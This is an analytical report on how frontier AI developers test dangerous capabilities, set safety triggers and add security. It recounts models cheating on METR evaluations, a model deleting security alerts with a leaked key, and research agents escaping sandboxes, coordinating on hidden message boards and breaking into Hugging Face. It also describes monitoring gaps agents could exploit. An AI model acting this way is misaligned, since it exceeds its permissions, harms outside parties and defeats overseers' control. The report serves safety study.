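A model that passes a fair test has the ability the test covers, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't elicit it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a measured example of weak elicitation. On a biology test about little-known laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or held back part of its answer on 30% of the questions, which explained its apparently poor score. The closely related GPT-5.2-Codex did so on only 0.1%. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such refusals as correct answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions on a test but refuses a random 30% of all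 the questions. It scores 56%, or 86% if refusals count as correct. The second score is slightly too high but much closer to the true 80%.

The program that runs the model, often called a scaffold, also affects the score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that comparisons between models can be distorted when each team uses its own best scaffold. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2-Thinking succeeded in 100%. But Irregular ran the newer model in OpenAI's coding tool and the older one in its own program, so the scores do not show which model is better at hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against instructions, and Irregular had to restart it.

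Tools can give a model abilities that it does not show without them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually gets wrong, so the gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. However, the agent did no better than o3 on tasks that needed little research, which suggests that much of its advantage came from its ability to search. During two other tests, the agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. Evaluators who saw only those results would have badly underestimated the agent.

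A model may also fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It can therefore cross a threshold without any change to its weights. Someone who steals the weights can keep adding tools for years, so a developer should protect the weights according to what the model may eventually be able to do.

A thief can also train the model further. OpenAI studied this before it publicly released the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and used its most effective reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in dangerous areas. The training improved the model's abilities, but according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025),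 the larger model still did not reach High in biology or cyber. This is much better evidence of safety than an ordinary test, since few attackers could have trained the model better than OpenAI. But it covers only the methods available in 2025, and later methods may improve the model further.

Testers may also make too few attempts. OpenAI runs each of its simulated network attacks 16 times and counts a single success as a pass. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, it will fail all 16 attempts in 44% of such tests, yet an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. When a model fails all 16 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 17%.

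Scores can be too high as well. A model with web access may look up an answer that it could not have worked out, so a score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the model did the task itself. OpenAI's practice networks also have fewer distractions than real ones and no defenders trying to stop the attack.

### What fails at the frontier

Tests run out of hard tasks as models improve. Only five of the 228 tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are meant to take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, testers know that its ability exceeds what the test can measure, but not by how much.

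Developers can write harder tests, but the results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. When OpenAI replaced its set of hacking puzzles in 2025, models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. The company had to retest o3 and o4-mini to compare them with ChatGPT agent, which was only slightly better. Without the retest, the agent's lower score could have looked like a decline.

Models also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

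METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first depends on METR catching the cheating, and may be too low, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. The second lacks data from several of the most informative long tasks, and its upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. The third treats cheating as real work and is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Even the narrowest interval, from 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings,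 or a year of progress if time horizons double every four months.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but a trend is least useful when a model departs from it, and that is when a developer most needs a working test. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

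Cheating is harder to dismiss in a hacking test, where it can demonstrate the ability that testers are looking for. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, used the key to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the mistake but described the behaviour as realistic. A real attacker would do the same, so a tester who simply marked the attempt as a failure would miss important evidence of the model's hacking ability.

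The model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. A model that recognises a test may hide an ability, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks that ability.

### Early-warning tests

A developer can't run its most thorough tests on every version of every model, so it usually begins with cheap ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment:

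- A relative assessment compares the new model with one that the developer already considers safe. It relies mostly on automated tests and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model can do something that has so far held attackers back, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and longer if the first results are worrying.
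- A threat simulation reproduces much of an attack, for instance by giving novices a harmless version of the laboratory work with and without AI. It provides the most direct evidence, but costs too much to repeat for every model.

Some developers also monitor perplexity or simple test scores during training. An unusual jump can prompt them to test the model properly and tighten security for the rest of the run. This could shorten the time a dangerous model is protected only by security meant for a weaker one. Partial credit, such as counting the completed steps of an attack, can give further warning. But the Forum cautions that early scores still don't reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

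### How far apart tests can be

The Frontier Model Forum says many developers may plan to assess a model fully after a set rise in scores or a set period of time, even if it seems far from a threshold. They could also retest whenever training compute grows by a set factor, such as two or four. A compute rule would catch a large training run between two scheduled tests. However, it would miss improvements from better tools, which may need no training, so a developer also needs a time limit.

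Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a developer tests its best model every six months. Between tests, that length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the developer's best model can complete 10-hour tasks at one test, it may have a model that can complete 28-hour tasks just before the next test. The table shows the growth for other intervals.

| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
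| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

The safety margin has to cover this growth and also the growth during the lead time of whatever security measure the test triggers. If the doubling time is D, the interval between tests is I, and the lead time is L, then

trigger = feared ability / 2^((I + L)/D)

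Suppose the developer fears a model that can manage 40-hour tasks, tests every six months, and needs nine months to put a measure in place. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, the developer should start work on the measure when a model manages tasks of about 3 hours. If it tests every three months instead, it can wait until 5 hours. If it keeps the six-month interval but cuts the lead time to one month, it can wait until about 12 hours.

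Measurement error requires a larger margin. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the top of its range was 5 hours and 50 minutes, about 2.2 times as long. To allow for an error of that size, a developer would have to lower the 3-hour trigger to about 1.4 hours. Models may reach a trigger that low so early that waiting for it hardly differs from starting immediately, especially for measures with long lead times.

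The formula also assumes that ability grows smoothly. In practice, a developer trains a new model every few months, and most of the growth may come with a single model. The developer should therefore test each new model in addition to running its scheduled tests.

METR has sometimes built a margin into its conclusions. After testing GPT-5, it judged that neither that model nor further incremental development of similar models was likely to let AI automate AI research or spread copies of itself beyond human control. It could then treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as one of those increments. This saves work, but it depends on recognising when a model is no longer an incremental improvement.

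### Acting when a developer cannot rule out a crossing

When tests are unclear, developers have increasingly strengthened protections if they can't show that a model is below a threshold, instead of waiting until they can show that it is above one.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required those protections unless it had found a model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had found that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold, but expected that a later one might not be. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided to start work on the protections before any model required them. The protections filtered dangerous requests and secured the model's weights.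 Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and early limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 for a slightly different reason. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and each new one was only a little better than the last. OpenAI worried that it could dismiss every small step and still end up with a model that had crossed the threshold. Seven experts thought the agent could greatly help people who had some laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set such people back by months. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 the following month.

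For cyber, OpenAI used "canary thresholds", which are minimum scores on three tests covering professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considers reaching all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because even the best test leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule that rating out. OpenAI later used similar reasoning when it said it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra.

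| Model | Date | Area | Reason for acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Biological and similar weapons | Anthropic could not show that it was far enough below the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Small improvements had added up in models already close to the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cyber | It passed all three canary thresholds |

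Little evidence separated GPT-5.3-Codex from its predecessor. OpenAI had withheld a High rating from GPT-5.2-Codex because it was not consistent enough. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. They did equally well on the hacking puzzles. The clearest improvement was on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in Irregular's separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. A developer that required clear proof could easily have waited for a later model before assigning the High rating.

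Even with the burden of proof reversed, a developer can still show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI ruled out High capability in self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was no better than its predecessor at diagnosing 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. But this requires a test that the model can still fail. As fewer test tasks remain hard for models, developers will be able to rule out fewer abilities, and the precaution will apply to more models by default.

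### False alarms and missed crossings

A precaution is worth taking if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, H is the expected harm if it has crossed and the developer does nothing, and C is the cost of the protections. If H is 50 times C, the developer should act whenever p is above 2%. Few of the tests described here could show that the chance is lower than that. If H is only three times C, the developer should wait until p is above about 33%. The rule of acting when a developer can't rule out a crossing therefore makes sense for severe dangers and fairly cheap protections, and much less sense for mild dangers or expensive protections.

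The known drawbacks of these three precautions look fairly small. Anthropic expected its filters to need a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests. OpenAI diverts suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests to the weaker GPT-5.2, and it expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. But some of the people affected are security professionals, whose work can look like an attack. OpenAI offers them special access, although a false alarm can still slow the defenders the precaution is meant to help.

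Missing a crossing could be far worse, especially if someone steals the weights in the meantime. OpenAI's staff made this argument for ChatGPT agent. Fortune (2025) quotes one as saying that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he could not say for sure that it was dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, agreed in *Risky Business* and recommended that other developers take the same approach.

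False alarms of this kind are often early alarms. If the next model crosses the threshold six months later, the developer has paid for six months of unnecessary protection, but has also had that time to test and repair it before it was needed. The cyber alarm was probably not very early, if at all, since an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face about five months after GPT-5.3-Codex appeared. The biological alarms are harder to judge. The laboratory trial in mid-2025 found that AI gave novices no significant help, but AISI found that it made non-experts much better at planning such work.

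The rule can also lose much of its value if the developer does not implement the required protections. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for High cyber ability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this interpretation of the framework but admitted its wording was ambiguous.

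Precautionary activation works best for measures that a developer can switch on quickly and later remove. Anthropic said it might lift or adjust its ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. A developer can't do that with a secure building, so a false alarm would cost much more, and the developer would need the alarm much earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cyber but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High two or three months later. That much warning is useful for setting up monitoring software, but it is much shorter than the 6 to 12 months that RAND allows for SL3.

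## Can security be added once a threshold is in sight?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. Six months later, in August, it found that a later model, Astra, might be Critical. Near the end of those six months, AI agents it was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then had to tighten the security of its research systems while still using them, and it published unusually detailed accounts of the work. Those accounts are the best evidence so far of how much security a developer can add late, although most of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

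### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in to training runs in May and June. The company was training several research models that it never meant to release. Many of the agents in these runs worked on isolated machines, where they were not supposed to contact each other or use the internet. But the machines could reach a shared internal service for installing software. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent got onto the internet through a weakness in the same service, and agents later used the service as a message board.

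An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Security staff removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests. On 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline lists the service as rebuilt, the agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.

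This first attempt to add security late failed almost immediately. The staff had repaired a broken service before they understood that agents were using it to escape their test environment.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of them already had the right answer but carried on because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found it.

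Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, after agents had spent most of a week attacking its internal networks. By the time OpenAI responded, the agents had full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### From the break-in to the October restart

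| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI's first repair |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI receives an alert, identifies its models as the source and discloses this |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet its new controls |
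| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run reaches the internet; OpenAI stops the run and later pauses other work with its most capable models |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training those models |

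None of these pauses stopped all of OpenAI's work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the break-in the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run longer, until 39 days after linking its models to the break-in, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

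The wider autumn pause lasted somewhat less than 11 days. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI spotted the problem on 20 September and resumed training on 1 October. But it first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause afterwards.

The evidence about Astra built up quickly. On 6 August, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. It then tested the model for another three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it found and used two flaws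 that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led tests, it also defeated the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI gained 25 days by starting to add security before these later results came in. The break-in had led it to start hardening its research systems 18 days before the first warning about Astra. If it had started on 7 August and needed the same 39 days, the large run would have restarted around 15 September.

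### A break-in below the top threshold

Most of the activity in the July break-in came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and some agents running Sol also took part. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated Sol as High. It describes Astra as the first model it has designated Critical, its top rating, so the research model had not received that rating either.

This is a serious problem for any plan that saves its strictest containment for the top threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against the model itself during development only at Critical, its top threshold. At High, it requires them only before large-scale internal use or release, so the company could run an internal hacking test without them.

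Perhaps the research model had crossed the Critical threshold and nobody had noticed. The agents did something close to the novel attacks in OpenAI's definition, although people could disagree about how hardened the targets were. Jakub Pachocki's admission that OpenAI had underestimated the model fits this explanation. If so, the threshold was reasonable but the trigger came late.

It is also possible that no single agent had the ability. The agents divided up the work, shared what they found and pooled the computing power of separate test runs. OpenAI says this made them capable of well beyond what an individual agent might achieve. A developer that tests one agent at a time could underestimate what its agents can do together, even if it tests each one well.

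Third, the test conditions may have mattered more than the model's ability. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers, set tasks that may have had no solution, and let agents reason about them at great length. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal program and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Training probably contributed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their training environment, which can reinforce that behavior.

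OpenAI's later tests support this last explanation. The company put models in a simulation of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting but off-limits targets nearby. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. By this measure, the model with the higher capability rating was the safer one to test. The result is weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere, because OpenAI based the test on an incident it had already learned from in its safety work on Astra. Still, a capability threshold measures what a model can do, and a developer also needs to know how likely the model is to do it without permission.

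All three explanations are reasons to start containment well before Critical. OpenAI has in effect done this, since its new monitoring rule starts at Sol's level. If that rule had applied in July, it should have covered the research model. A developer could also tie containment to its own decisions, so that it doesn't have to estimate a model's ability first. For example, it could require full monitoring whenever it switches off a model's refusals for a hacking test.

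### What OpenAI added and what it cost

In the new monitoring system, detectors that watch a model's internal activity pass anything suspicious to larger automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events. The most serious alerts should come within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The whole process could therefore take about an hour.

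OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, so the increase across a whole company is smaller if it monitors only some of its work. For example, if monitored models account for half of the computing a company uses to run models, monitoring adds about 10% to the total.

Suppose OpenAI had monitored the affected work from 12 May, when the first note appeared, until the alert on 19 July. If the amount of computing was fixed, a 20% overhead would have reduced the work done by about a sixth. OpenAI would have lost about 11 days of work over those 68 days, slightly less than in the two-week pause. This comparison is rough, because the monitoring and the pause would not have covered exactly the same work. But it suggests that OpenAI saved little by leaving the monitoring off, even before counting the damage to Hugging Face and the longer delay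 to its largest run.

Isolation was harder to add than monitoring. OpenAI put stronger barriers around any code written by a model, and separated risky work from the internet so that a single failure would not open a connection. It also removed vulnerable shared services, reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges, and began using its own models to attack its defences. Because OpenAI had to move each kind of work into the new environments, and sometimes change it first, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. It moved safety and alignment work first so that the pause would delay it less than other research.

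OpenAI says all this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a total. Some of the loss came from models it could no longer use. In an update to its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. It also decided not to resume training the model that reached the internet in September. OpenAI also warns that Astra's extra checks can interrupt customers' legitimate work, including defending computer networks.

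Much of the speed depended on earlier work. OpenAI had been improving its protections against cyber misuse with each release since February, and had added detectors of a model's internal activity for GPT-5.6. It had also monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. In a July post about putting a long-running internal model back into use, OpenAI described a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. The company could therefore extend tools it already had. A developer without such tools would probably need longer to do the same work.

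In a briefing reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI described the measures as part of a general tightening of standards as models improve, not just a response to the break-in. That may be true of its plans, but the break-in clearly affected the schedule, since OpenAI paused work in its research clusters immediately afterwards.

### How the new measures performed

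OpenAI says the safeguards it used for released products in July would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI could have prevented it by applying existing protections to its tests, without a long development project. OpenAI also replayed records of the incident through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

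The replay probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked. While investigating the incident, OpenAI made its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replay included those improvements, it tested the monitor on a case that had helped shape it. A replay also can't show whether staff would have understood the alert and acted on it. People had seen warning signs in late May, and the cyber tests still went ahead.

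The September lapse was a fairer test because nobody had planned it. An agent was supposed to research a question using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a configuration error that gave it limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

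So detection worked, isolation failed and the response was slow. The reported consequences were minor. A response of just under three hours would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to get from their escape to the break-in. A future model working ten times as fast would take about three hours, so the same response would leave almost no time to spare.

The lapse came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run under the new requirements. OpenAI had argued that training was safe on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks and says either would have prevented the access.

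Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the improved environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors, and in one experiment they passed information between environments meant to be completely separate. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses it found. It also decided to train its frontier models on stored web pages instead of giving them live internet access. This is simpler than filtering a live connection, but it makes training less like the work the models will later do.

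One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the danger. An AI developer can work around the clock to secure its own systems and still be running software with a flaw that someone else fixed months earlier.

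On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had found the weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, so some may date from before the August hardening. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

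Before the break-in, METR had also examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the four weeks to 16 March. OpenAI began the reinforcement learning runs for its new research models in May and June, so the review could not have covered the model that drove the break-in. Outside reviews can find weaknesses that a company has missed, but they can't replace continuous monitoring when a new model may appear between reviews.

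The full extent of the agents' activity also took months to emerge. On 28 July OpenAI said that, besides Hugging Face's systems, its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The later figure comes from a much broader review, so it doesn't measure the size of the July incident, but it suggests that the agents' unauthorised activity went well beyond one unusual test.

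### Anthropic's search for flaws

Anthropic has also searched its own systems for flaws. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Amodei says the more than 18,000 security issues Anthropic found and fixed are typical of what companies across the industry find when they search with AI. Birchtree agrees and reports having seen higher counts at other companies, but gives no names or data.

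The number shows that AI can speed up the search for ordinary flaws. It is much weaker evidence of how secure Anthropic is now, because Amodei's figure doesn't separate dangerous flaws from trivial ones or include an estimate of how many remain. A second, independent search could help estimate the remainder. Suppose it found 1,000 issues and 900 of them were among the original 18,000. The first search would then have found about 90% of the total, which implies about 20,000 issues, including 1,900 that neither search had found. Even this estimate would probably be too low, since both searches would tend to miss the most obscure flaws.

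Anthropic's isolated computing clusters are closer to OpenAI's measures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company also replaced some third-party software with its own. It therefore depends less on other companies to fix flaws, although new software can have new ones. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse.

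thezvi, who is generally critical of Amodei's essay, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social ones. His doubts concern more capable systems. Anthropic's repairs may be good evidence that a developer can protect itself against flaws that current AI can find, but a better model may find others.

### What took weeks and what took longer

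The table sorts the measures by how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic got them working. OpenAI rarely gives an exact start date, so most of these times are counted from 20 July, when it linked its models to the break-in.

| Measure | Time taken | What remained unfinished or uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing risky work | Immediately after the break-in | Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
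| Monitoring training and tests that use tools | Required within about four weeks | The automatic stop failed on 20 September |
| Rules for responding to alerts | Announced within about five weeks | Staff were unsure in September whether the run should have stopped |
| Stronger isolation | Enough to restart the large run after 39 days | Agents found more flaws in September |
| Training without live internet access | In place after about ten weeks | New flaws could still give a model access |
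| Finding and fixing ordinary flaws | Over 18,000 at Anthropic by 30 November, from an unstated start | Number of remaining flaws unknown |
| Outside confirmation of OpenAI's repairs | Not complete after three months | METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes by 22 October |
| SL5 buildings, chips and staff vetting | No evidence | Neither company reported building them in this period |

OpenAI's revised framework is also unfinished work, since it apparently had not been published by early December. The delay matters because staff need to know which protections a future model requires, even if those protections already exist.

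On this evidence, a developer can add monitoring and basic isolation within weeks if it already has the tools, the staff and the willingness to stop work. It should expect the first version to have gaps. OpenAI's July repair failed almost immediately and its August controls failed after a few weeks, so a safety margin has to include time for testing and a second round of repairs. If OpenAI had counted its isolation as finished on 28 August, it would have underestimated the lead time by at least a month.

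The record contains very little evidence about protection from human thieves. Most of the new measures were meant to contain OpenAI's own models, and neither company has rated its improvements on RAND's scale. On 7 August OpenAI announced stronger encryption and other protections for model weights, but it did not say how long they had taken to build or which attackers they could stop. The speed of OpenAI's software repairs is therefore no reason to expect a developer to reach SL3 in less than the 6 to 12 months RAND allows, or to reach SL5 without years of work.

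## Do developers keep to their triggers when it is costly?

OpenAI held back its largest training run for 39 days in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI alone decided when its repairs were good enough to restart training. Most triggers likewise leave the developer to write the threshold, run the test, judge whether its security is sufficient, and bear the losses from any delay. While it waits, its rivals can gain customers, staff and research time.

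### Why a developer might avoid its own trigger

A precaution is worth taking if the chance of a crossing (p) times the expected harm (H) is greater than the cost of the protections (C). But much of the harm falls on other people. A developer that would bear only a share s of the harm gains from the precaution only if p × s × H > C.

If the harm H is 50 times the precaution's cost C, society gains from the precaution once the probability p is above 2%, but a developer that would bear a tenth of the harm gains only when p is above 20%. When p is between 2% and 20%, staff have to argue for acting against the company's interest, using evidence that reasonable people dispute.

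A trigger can fail without anyone lying, because a company can raise the threshold, test less often, read an unclear result generously, or decide that its security standard was too broad. These options become more tempting when crossing the threshold has severe consequences. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have meant very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

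### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In October 2024, Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If two companies had such a clause, each could cite the other's next model as a reason to lower its safeguards before either model was finished.

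Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0:

- Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
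- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- It might be impossible for one company to provide the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

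Anthropic argues more broadly that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge.

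Critics objected more to what people had been led to believe than to the reasoning. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals did not follow. He accepted that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In a second post, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

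Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and used the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They think admitting the constraint openly is better, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

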